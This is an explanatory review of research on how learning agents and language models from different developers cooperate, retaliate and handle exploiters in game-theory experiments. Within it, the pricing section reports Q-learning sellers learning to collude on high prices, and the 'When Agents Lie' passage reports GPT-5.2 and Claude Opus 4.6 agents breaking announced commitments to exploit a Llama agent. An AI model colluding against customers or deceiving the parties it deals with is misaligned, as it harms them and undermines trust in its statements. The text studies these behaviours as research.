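Suppose that in each round an agent scores 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. In run A, the agents learn to defect in the first round and then play win-stay, lose-shift, cooperating only after rounds in which both made the same choice. When two of these agents play each other, they both defect once and cooperate from then on. In run B, the agents learn ordinary tit-for-tat. The table shows what happens when an agent from run A plays one from run B.

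| Round | Agent from run A | Agent from run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects | Defects |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates |
| 5 | Defects | Defects |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects |

Agents from run A treat a round of mutual defection as the signal to resume cooperating, so agent A cooperates in round 3. Agent B defects in that round because it is still retaliating for round 2. B returns the cooperation in round 4, but A then defects to retaliate for round 3. The pattern repeats every three rounds, and each agent averages 1.67 points instead of 3. Each faces a partner that defects in two rounds out of three, even though neither is an exploiter.

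### Measuring cross-play

Researchers usually measure this problem by training several agents separately and having each play all the others. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, arranged the results in a matrix with a row for each agent that moves first and a column for each agent that moves second. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the average of the other cells is the cross-play score.

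Their main test was Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with hints. The maximum score is 25. They trained 12 agents with each method, and every pair played 10,000 games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
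| Other-play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, even though the cross-play scores differ. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card". The 12 agents differed in both network design and random starting points, which probably widened the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. A self-play agent from earlier work scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in the random start.

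The other-play training method discourages arbitrary codes. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but two agents trained separately pick the same one only a ninth of the time, so they average 0.11 points. Other-play agents choose the tenth lever because it is the only one that strangers can single out. In Hanabi, the method shuffles the card colours separately for each player during training, so a code tied to a particular colour stops working.

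All players in these games receive the same score, so nobody gains by cheating and an agent never has to consider whether a strange move is hostile. In a social dilemma, a low cross-play score could come from misunderstanding, exploitation or justified retaliation. A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores can also be meaningless, since agents that always defect score just as poorly with strangers as with their training partners. Researchers therefore need to test agents against partners whose behaviour is known, as well as against other trained agents.

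### Meeting strangers in Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced 21 games and about 85 tests of this sort. Agents first train in a game with their own group. They then stop learning and play alongside unfamiliar agents, either as "residents" (the majority) or as "visitors" (the minority). The score is the average reward of the agents under test. The researchers trained the unfamiliar agents to behave in particular ways and sometimes added simple rules, such as cleaning a river only if others do. The tests therefore show how agents cope with strangers designed to behave in particular ways, not with the agents another training run would typically produce.

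In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, eight players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When two players meet, the tokens they have collected determine how they play. Some of the unfamiliar agents cooperate until partners have defected on them twice, then defect against everyone for the rest of the game. A stricter variant does this after a single defection.

Because the hair-trigger agents do not retaliate only against the agent that defected, one defection can lead the whole group to defect. Suppose a visitor defects once against one of seven hair-trigger agents and never again. If each agent that has started defecting next meets one that is still cooperating, the number of defectors in the group rises from one to two, then to four, then to all seven. A visitor from a group that opens with a defection, like the agents from run A, could therefore end cooperation even if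 its strategy is not exploitative.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms. With each, they trained selfish agents on their own reward and prosocial agents on the group's average reward. The table gives the range of scores across the three algorithms. The last column is for an agent trained on the test itself, which gives a rough upper limit.

| Situation | Selfish | Prosocial | Trained on the test |
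|---|---|---|---|
| With their own training partners | 7.1–7.3 | 18.6–22.8 | – |
| Visited by two defectors | 7.0–7.4 | 6.2–6.6 | 7.8 |
| Visiting unconditional cooperators | 21.3–30.9 | 5.5–6.0 | 55.7 |
| Visiting conditional cooperators that forgive one defection | 33.3–52.3 | 7.5–10.1 | 60.8 |
| Visiting hair-trigger conditional cooperators | 24.1–32.9 | 7.9–9.1 | 36.8 |

The prosocial agents cooperated well among themselves, but two defectors in a group of eight cut their scores by about two thirds. The prosocial agents could have avoided the defectors and kept cooperating with each other. Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting, since prosocial agents meet only cooperative partners in training and never learn to deal with defectors.

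The selfish agents did much better among the conditional cooperators, but this doesn't show that they had learned to reciprocate. They had mostly defected in training, and they probably exploited the strangers until the retaliation spread to everyone. Leibo and colleagues expected the best strategy to be cooperating until near the end and then defecting. That strategy should earn about the same however quickly the strangers retaliate. Yet even the agents trained on these tests earned 60.8 when the strangers forgave one defection and only 36.8 when they forgave none. This suggests that these agents also defected early, and that retaliation spreading to everyone made exploitation less profitable without preventing it.

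Prosocial visitors may have earned little simply because "cooperate" tokens were scarce. The later description of the game in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) points out that seven cooperators use up these tokens, which makes it hard for an eighth player to earn much by cooperating.

### Conditional cooperators and turn-takers at the river

Prosocial agents coped better with conditional cooperators in Clean Up, a seven-player version of the river-cleaning game. With their own training partners, selfish agents earned nothing and the best prosocial group averaged 188.6 per agent. When three free riders joined four members of that group, the four averaged only 28.4. When six members played with one agent that cleaned as long as at least one other agent did, the six averaged 250.5.

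More suspicious visitors cleaned only if at least two others were cleaning. With two such visitors, two residents have to start, but one can then stop, because each visitor counts the other visitor and the remaining resident. If the last resident stops too, so do the visitors, and two residents have to return to the river to restart them. The best prosocial group averaged 271.7 in this test. A group that always kept enough cleaners at work could do well without noticing that the visitors' cooperation was conditional.

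In another Clean Up test, a harmless convention can look like defection. Four strangers all clean for 250 steps and then all eat apples for 250, starting with cleaning in one version and eating in the other. Leibo and colleagues warn that an agent that never forgives would treat the strangers that eat first as defectors and retaliate, when it should clean while they eat and switch when they do.

All six types of trained agent scored 14 to 32 percent lower when the strangers ate first. But the agents trained on these tests scored 42 percent lower, so this version is harder to do well in. The scores don't show whether any agent mistook the strangers for free riders.

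### Newer results on the same tests

Agapiou and colleagues expanded Melting Pot to more than 50 games and 250 tests, with a wider range of partners that reciprocate. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, one partner defects until it is punished and then switches to tit-for-tat, so an agent does well only if it can retaliate and then cooperate. Another partner plays tit-for-tat but sometimes defects without provocation, and an agent has to forgive those defections to avoid a cycle of alternating retaliation.

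In the coin-collecting game, a harsh reciprocator defects for 100 steps after its partner takes a single coin of the wrong colour. A generous one waits until its partner has taken three within 150 steps, then defects for 150 steps. These two never met in the tests, but their rules suggest that a single wrong coin would provoke the harsh agent, whose punishment would soon provoke the generous one. The harsh agent would finish punishing first, find its partner still taking its coins and start again. The fight could continue indefinitely, even though both rules allow for peace.

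None of the algorithms that Agapiou and colleagues tested learned to cooperate in the coin game. The published scores still look good because the scale runs from the worst agent to the best, and the random agent did extremely badly. Prosocial agents did better than selfish ones in several dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, but worse on average across the suite.

A later contest tested entries from 23 teams in 51 situations they had not seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether the best entries won by cooperating well. Other researchers had labelled each situation with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. For each entry, Tešić and colleagues estimated a probability of success for every ability and a base rate for situations that did not require it, then multiplied these together to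 predict the entry's score.

Suppose an entry has a base rate of 0.9 and a reciprocity score of 0.5. The model uses seven abilities, so in a situation that requires none of them, the predicted score is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. If the situation requires only reciprocity, the prediction is 0.9⁶ × 0.5, or 0.27.

The highest-scoring entries had higher base rates, which means they did best where cooperation wasn't needed. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The winner used rules that its designers had written for the particular games, with no learning. A high overall score in this contest is therefore weak evidence that an agent can cooperate with strangers.

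We can learn even less from the contest about exclusion and punishment. The labels for partner choice and ostracism applied to exactly the same situations as the label for time pressure, so the analysis can't separate an agent's ability to shut out exploiters from its ability to act quickly. The labels for sanctioning and teaching also overlapped completely.

### Retaliation among pricing programs

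Pricing programs offer a more direct test, because each seller gains by undercutting the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues trained Q-learning sellers together until they settled on high prices, then forced one to cut its price. The other seller cut its price too, and both gradually returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts and then resume cooperation.

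High prices alone do not show that sellers have learned to retaliate. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that high prices can result from too little exploration. A seller that has rarely tried a lower price may never learn that undercutting would be more profitable, so it may keep its price high even without a threat of retaliation.

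Forcing one seller to cut its price gives better evidence of retaliation. How much the price war costs that seller is more informative than the later return to high prices, because two fixed policies that react only to the latest prices must eventually settle into a repeating pattern. They may return to the earlier high prices even if neither policy amounts to deliberate punishment.

These sellers had trained together. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) examined whether such policies still work outside the setting in which they were trained. Collusion consistently broke down, and the sellers priced as they would in a single round of competition. Collusion did survive when the researchers restricted the sellers' strategies, which left less room for overfitting to one rival.

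This supports the view that learned retaliation depends heavily on the training partner. Here the failure helps customers because it lowers prices. It also means that firms could make collusion more robust by agreeing on how to design their programs, even if they never discuss prices.

### Judging partners by results alone

An agent could try to avoid the problem of unfamiliar signals by ignoring its partner's actions and looking only at its own rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, built such an agent. It has one cooperative and one selfish policy, and it uses the cooperative one as long as its average reward is above a threshold:

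T = (1 − α)·R_C + α·R_D

R_C is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, and R_D is its average reward when it cooperates with a defector. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. If R_C is 3, R_D is 0 and α is 0.2, the agent cooperates while it averages more than 2.4 points. A partner that has defected can restore cooperation sooner by raising the agent's reward.

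Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that a partner earns more in the long run by cooperating with this agent than by keeping the agent's reward below the threshold. The proof assumes that long-run average rewards do not depend on where the game started, so it does not cover games where early damage is permanent.

The researchers tested the outcome-based agent in a fishing game where two players on opposite sides of a lake can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point, but 3 if it survives long enough to swim across to the other player. The researchers trained 50 pairs of selfish policies and 50 pairs of cooperative ones, then paired policies from this pool at random. The outcome-based agent did well with copies of itself, limited its losses to defectors and made cooperation worthwhile for its partner.

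The outcome-based agent did worse when rewards depended heavily on luck. In a version of the video game Pong, a player gains 1 point by scoring and the other loses 2, so their combined total is highest if neither scores. In a risky version, the other player has a one in ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is still 2, but it can take a long time to show up in the rewards. The table compares the outcome-based agent with the "teacher" that Lerer and Peysakhovich used in the coin game, which judges each action by its expected effect.

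| | Ordinary Pong | Risky Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting, outcome-based agent | 3.3 | −5.7 |
| Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting, teacher | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Agent's loss to a defector, outcome-based agent | 4.6 | 12.2 |
| Agent's loss to a defector, teacher | 5.2 | 3.1 |

The loss is relative to what the agent would have earned by defecting throughout. In the risky game, which lasted 1,000 steps, a partner earned more by exploiting the outcome-based agent than by cooperating with it. With the teacher, a partner still earned more by cooperating, but the teacher has to observe the partner's actions and estimate their consequences, which takes much more computation.

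An agent that looks only at its own rewards still needs to share conventions with its partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer assume that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other. This is plausible in the fishing game, where cooperating just means leaving young fish alone. In games with several incompatible ways to cooperate, a partner who cooperates in a different way lowers the agent's reward just as an exploiter would, so the agent retaliates against both.

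### When agents disagree about what is fair

Even if two agents understand each other's actions, they may disagree about which outcome counts as cooperation. Suppose two players have to agree on one of two plans and get nothing if they don't. One plan gives 4 points to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other gives 2 to each. An agent trained to maximise the total prefers the first plan, which yields 5 points instead of 4, while an agent trained to prefer equal shares insists on the second. If each punishes departures from its own standard, both can end up with nothing.

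Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) call this problem normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They point out that most research uses games with a single cooperative outcome that all players can accept. In their experiments, methods that usually produce cooperation failed when agents had learned different cooperative outcomes. Agents cooperated much more when they could switch between standards of fairness depending on their partner.

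An agent that accepts whatever standard its partner uses can be exploited by a partner that insists on a self-serving one. If it accepts only its own standard, it will sometimes fight with partners that would have cooperated. Stastny and colleagues conclude that adapting to different standards can't eliminate this trade-off.

Melting Pot has a simpler test of whether agents will accept a convention they don't prefer. In a game called Bach or Stravinsky, two players earn points only if they choose the same composer, but each player earns more from a different composer. With their own training partners, all six types of agent scored between 7.8 and 10.8. When they visited a group that always chose Stravinsky, they scored between 0.9 and 2.3. An agent trained on the test scored 6.5, so the visitors would have earned more by choosing Stravinsky too.

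### Training methods that narrow the gap

Training with varied partners can help, as Weis and colleagues found with agents that had to work out whom they were facing. But it isn't always enough. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents together in Hanabi, and the agents still did not play well with partners from other training runs. The best results came from combining other-play with training agents to predict which cards were playable, which encouraged them to rely on facts about the game instead of private codes.

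Other-play helps most when everyone avoids arbitrary conventions. But in *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue that people often follow conventions from their own history, so an agent should learn to work with these too. Their method trains a set of agents by self-play, then uses the cross-play matrix to group agents that work well with the same partners, with each group representing one convention. They then train partners that can follow only some of the conventions, and finally train an agent by having it play with all these partners.

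The final agent has to test what its partner can do. If the partner can follow a better convention than the one it is using, the agent can steer the partner to that convention. Otherwise, the agent adapts. In several tasks, it was better than agents trained by earlier methods at finding the best convention its partner could follow. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) trains agents to estimate what a partner is doing when it is often out of sight. These agents had the best average results in two coordination games and one game from Melting Pot.

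ConventionPlay gives both players the same reward, so a failed attempt to change the convention loses them only some time or points. Testing a partner is riskier in a social dilemma. Agapiou and colleagues warn that if an agent defects once to see whether it can exploit its partner, the partner may respond by defecting for the rest of the game.

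## Do language models from different developers treat exploiters alike?

Agents built on one company's language model will often deal with agents built on another's. One view is that models from different developers should respond to exploiters in much the same way, because developers train them on much of the same text, including decades of writing about tit-for-tat and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The opposing view is that each developer's later training gives its models a distinct way of handling defection.

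Experiments since 2024 have found large differences between models, even though the models are trained on much of the same text. These differences depend only loosely on which company developed the model. Two models from one developer can differ more than models from rival developers, and a model that cooperates in one game may exploit other players in a different game.

### Populations built on a single model

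*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o in a donation game. In each round, half of the 12 agents could give up some of their units, and the recipient got twice that number. No two agents met twice, so an agent could not retaliate against whoever had exploited it. It could only give less to agents that had been stingy with others. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations and used the same model for every agent.

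On average, donations grew in the Claude populations, changed little in the Gemini populations and shrank in the GPT-4o populations. By the tenth generation, one Claude agent opened by giving 62 percent of its units and gave less to any agent whose last donation was under 24 percent. One GPT-4o agent opened with 6 percent and never gave more than 42 percent.

The starting sample of agents also mattered. Claude's populations became cooperative in only three of five runs. First-generation agents gave an average of 50 to 54 percent in those three runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population must start with some minimum level of generosity to become cooperative, although five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

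In another version, donors could also give up some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This option raised the final wealth of Claude populations, greatly reduced that of Gemini populations and hardly changed that of GPT-4o populations. Gemini agents punished in 14 percent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in under 2 percent and Claude agents in under 0.1 percent. Since the Claude agents almost never punished, their gain must have come from the threat of punishment or from chance differences between runs.

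These populations may also have changed for reasons unrelated to exploiters. Claude might write a more generous strategy each time it revises one, whether or not generosity helped the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they cannot rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the same problem in a different experiment by including a comparison without selection.

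### How models respond to being exploited

Repeated games between the same two players test this more directly, and early models already differed in them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 readily forgave partners that defected only occasionally, while GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, mostly against programs such as tit-for-tat. Each match had a known chance of ending after every round. Between phases, strategies gained or lost copies depending on their scores. The table shows how often each model cooperated in the round after its partner exploited it.

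| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 15.5% | 3.4% | – |
| 25% chance of ending | 18.5% | 1.7% | – |
| 10%, with a random player added in each phase | 23.4% | 11.0% | – |
| 10%, mostly against other language models | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

Gemini forgave least in every tournament. But GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often among other language models as it did among the programs, even though the chance of the match ending was the same. The figures therefore depend on a model's partners as well as on the model, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

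More forgiving models did not always do worse. In the tournament with three language models, Claude 3 Haiku grew from four copies to five, while the less forgiving GPT-4o mini shrank to three. Claude was also twice as likely to resume cooperation after exploiting a partner, which may have helped it restore mutual cooperation more often. Gemini and a program that estimated its partner's strategy did best, with six copies each. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a repeat could produce a different ranking.

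The models differed most when a match had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round. Another round is then too unlikely to make cooperation worthwhile, even with a tit-for-tat partner. Gemini cooperated in 2 percent of its moves and grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 percent of its moves and died out. It cooperated only about one time in six after a partner exploited it, but most matches ended before it could retaliate.

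*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models that anyone can download. Each played 30-round games against four programmed partners, two generous and two extortionate. The harsher extortioner cooperated 69 percent of the time after mutual cooperation and 54 percent after it had defected while the model cooperated, but never after the model had defected.

The researchers measured how much less often a model cooperated after a partner exploited it than after mutual cooperation. This measure is similar to the degree of reciprocity but counts only rounds in which the model itself had cooperated. The right-hand column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which five copies of a model played each other.

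| Model | Drop in cooperation after exploitation (points) | Change in ordinary agents' cooperation when two of five agents are resilient cooperators (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93 | +14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47 | +12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14 | −9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 9 | +1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −28 | −12 |

Qwen almost always retaliated. Llama cooperated more often after a partner exploited it, which rewards the exploiter. The two models that retaliated most, Qwen and DeepSeek's, are related, since DeepSeek made its model by training a Qwen model further.

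In the group experiment, each of five agents played ten rounds with every other agent, without knowing who its partner was. The researchers told none, two or all of the agents to act as resilient cooperators, which cooperate by default, retaliate briefly and then try to restore cooperation. When there were two resilient cooperators, they made up half of each ordinary agent's partners. The ordinary Qwen and DeepSeek agents then cooperated more, while the Llama and Gemma ones cooperated less.

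Qwen's increase may come only from ordinary agents returning the cooperation of those two partners, so it doesn't show that they also cooperated more with each other. The resilient cooperators themselves cooperated less in mixed groups than when all five agents had the same instructions, by 3.5 points for Qwen and 23.5 for Gemma.

Qwen's written reasoning shows one cause of its defections. It often calculated the expected payoff of a single round, treating the partner's choice as fixed, and concluded that defecting was better. Jung and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous partners and with extortioners then grew from 53 to 80 points. Llama's behaviour barely changed, and it still cooperated slightly more with extortioners.

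### When a longer memory hurts

Retaliation can also go wrong because a model is shown too many past rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 percent chance of continuing after each round. They varied the number of past rounds shown to the agents from none to 80. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba.

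Most models cooperated little when they saw no history, and they cooperated most when they saw only a few past rounds. Showing them more rounds than that reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 percent of Prisoner's Dilemma moves when it saw two past rounds and in 21 percent when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or above throughout.

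Liu and colleagues attribute the decline in cooperation to a change in how the models reason. A defection stays in the prompt for many rounds, and the models react to that record instead of considering what they could still gain by cooperating. Models that kept cooperating used more words about the future. When the researchers replaced the real history with an equally long record of cooperation, much of the lost cooperation returned, so prompt length alone cannot explain the decline. Asking models to answer without explicit reasoning often reduced the decline too.

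The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. When the model saw 80 rounds, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 points across all four games, including three it had not trained on. However, 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation, although the researchers had selected them only for their reasoning. The model may have learned to cooperate whatever happened, and the researchers did not test it against an exploiter, which could have revealed this.

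A long memory might be useful against a real exploiter, because an agent that remembers 80 defections has good reason not to trust its partner. In these games, however, both sides were copies of a model that could cooperate, so lasting distrust only hurt them.

### Similar averages, different agents

Agents can reach the same overall level of cooperation while responding differently to defection. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with nine downloadable models in place of the people. The 625 agents on a grid each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours. Cooperation levels varied widely between models, and the researchers chose a Llama 4 model for closer study because its average was closest to the human one.

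Cooperation among the Llama agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did in the human experiment. The agents cooperated 29 percent of the time on average, compared with 37 percent for people. Individual cooperation rates varied much less among the agents, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people.

The agents also followed different rules from people, often reacting more sharply to how many neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, agents on the grid responded to having more cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some measures closer to the human data but did not correct these differences.

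The experiment doesn't test whether such similar agents would all stop cooperating at once as the number of exploiters grows. Its payoffs also make it a weak test of self-protection, because an agent facing a defector gets nothing in that round whether it cooperates or defects.

### Differences within one developer's models

The broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always-defect. They behaved similarly in games that reward coordination or thinking several steps ahead, but varied far more in their willingness to cooperate. The similarity fits the idea that shared training text produces shared abilities.

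| Developer | Model | Cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two Claude Haiku models | 39–40% |
| Anthropic | Four larger Claude models | 69–72% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 57% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini | 39% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini | 6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |

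Affonso finds that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. The table supports this mainly for Anthropic's larger models. Cooperation varies by about 50 points among Google's models and by about as much among OpenAI's, and GPT-5.4 is closer to Gemini 3 Flash than to GPT-5 Nano. Over time, cooperation rose in Google's Flash models and fell in OpenAI's Mini models.

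Other studies find large differences between models from the same developer. In Liu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B kept cooperating when given a long memory, while a smaller model in the same family stopped. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that altering the effects of later training in Llama models changed how much groups of them cooperated, so models that share pretraining can still differ in how much they cooperate. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when researchers ask for aggressive strategies, those from Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperate with each other 41 percent of the time and those from Gemini 2.5 Flash 8 percent.

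An average cooperation rate combines a model's behavior toward exploiters and cooperators, so a high rate may include cooperation with exploiters and a low one may include defection against cooperators. The last of Affonso's ten rounds is more revealing because no partner can retaliate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated about 57 percent of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. If Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 behaved the same way when playing each other, Gemini would exploit Claude in more than half of their final rounds.

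### Copies and strangers

A model might treat its own copies better than it treats other models. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B in a two-player public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, a player could contribute up to 10 points, and each point contributed gave both players 0.8 points. The researchers told some models that they were playing another AI agent and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

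The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it was told it was playing itself. Both players in a pair had instructions to favour either the common good or their own payoff. In the second version, the researchers reworded the prompt, stopped reminding models who their partner was and no longer asked for their reasoning.

| Model | Common good, first version | Common good, second version | Own payoff, first version | Own payoff, second version |
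|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first version, being told that their partner was a copy made selfish agents more generous and cooperative agents less generous. Most of this effect disappeared in the second version, and some of it reversed. When four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played for the common good, those told they were playing themselves contributed up to 2.5 points more in a round. Telling agents that they are playing copies can therefore affect cooperation, but these results do not show that models generally favour their copies.

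In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, which come from different developers. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six games. Before acting, each agent wrote a private plan and then announced what it would do, but it didn't have to do what it announced.

The clearest results come from the Diner's Dilemma, in which five agents split a restaurant bill. Everyone gets 3 points if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. An agent that switches to an expensive meal gains 3.8 points and lowers each other agent's score by 1.2, whatever the others order. The table shows average points per round when one agent joined four copies of a different model and announced its order first.

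| Lone agent | Other four agents | Lone agent's points | Each other agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The GPT and Claude agents ordered expensive meals and took advantage of Llama. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as talk that need not be true. Llama ended up with even less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

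Llama cooperated less with exploiters than with other Llama agents, but still often enough to lose heavily. If the other four agents always order expensive meals, a lone agent gets −1.8 for a cheap meal and 2 for an expensive one. Llama's average payoff of 0.82 with GPT therefore implies that it ordered cheap meals in about 31 percent of rounds, and its average of 0.02 with Claude implies about 52 percent. The other agents' payoffs imply the same shares. In groups made up only of Llama agents, all five ordered cheap meals almost every time.

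Trust in announcements can't fully explain Llama's cooperation, because agents in the all-Llama groups usually announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. They broke 98 percent of their announcements, about the same share as GPT-5.2 agents did in their own groups. But the Llama agents' breaches benefited everyone, so breaking an announcement isn't always exploitation. In the combinations where agents broke the most announcements, they had already described more than 90 percent of the breaches in their private plans, although a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision.

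Honesty does not guarantee cooperation either. At first, Claude and GPT each told the other they would order cheap meals but ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were truthfully saying they would order expensive meals. Their trust in each other rose to about 4 on a five-point scale, even though they had never cooperated.

### What weakens the comparisons

Models can respond to the story around a game as well as its payoffs. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 played the same games differently depending on the setting, such as whether it involved friends sharing. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tests how the format of an agent's persona, the framing of the rules and the presentation of past rounds affect play in four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

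The software that reads a model's answers can make the model look like an exploiter. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the program records a defection if it can't read an answer after one retry. A model that often gets the format wrong would then look more hostile than other models, and a partner that retaliates would widen the difference.

A model may also recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma and repeat what it learned about the game in training. To make this less likely, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two actions green and brown, and Affonso used random letters. Jung and colleagues kept the usual labels, C and D. But new labels don't hide the payoffs, so a capable model may still recognise the game.

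Most of these games last about ten rounds, which is too short to reveal the effects of a long memory. GPT-OSS-20B would look dependable in a test that showed it two past rounds, but unreliable if it saw 80. Most of the studies also use copies of one model in each group, so they don't show how an agent treats exploiters from another developer.

Developers often replace models within months, and a successor may behave differently. Affonso's results suggest that replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would have given a company an agent that rarely cooperated instead of one that cooperated half the time. The results in these studies are evidence that models can differ, but they are a less reliable guide to current products because the leading developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

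### Differences that recur

A few differences between models appear in more than one study. For example, GPT-4o Mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments and Affonso's games. But Gemini cooperated in 85 percent of moves in the tournaments when matches had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, and in only 29 percent in Affonso's study, where the model knew which round was the last. One model may therefore still cooperate more than another in a new experiment, even if both models' cooperation rates change.

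Gemini models also responded strongly to the end of a game in both studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating when another round became unlikely, and Gemini 3 Pro stopped in the known final round. This pattern is more specific than low cooperation, and it appeared in both generations of the model.

Several Llama models were slow to protect themselves. Llama 2 forgave readily, Llama 3.1 8B failed to retaliate, and Llama 4 Maverick repeatedly lost to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. But Llama 4 Maverick often cut its contributions towards the end of Long and Teplica's two-player games, so it is not simply more generous.

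Claude models were the most cooperative in three of the comparisons, from Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude Opus 4.6 exploited Llama in the Diner's Dilemma, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected nearly every time in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games. The contrast may be partly due to how much an agent gives up by cooperating. An agent that orders a cheap meal loses 3.8 points, and the other four gain 4.8 in total. In Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses 1 or 2 points, and its partner gains 3 or 4.

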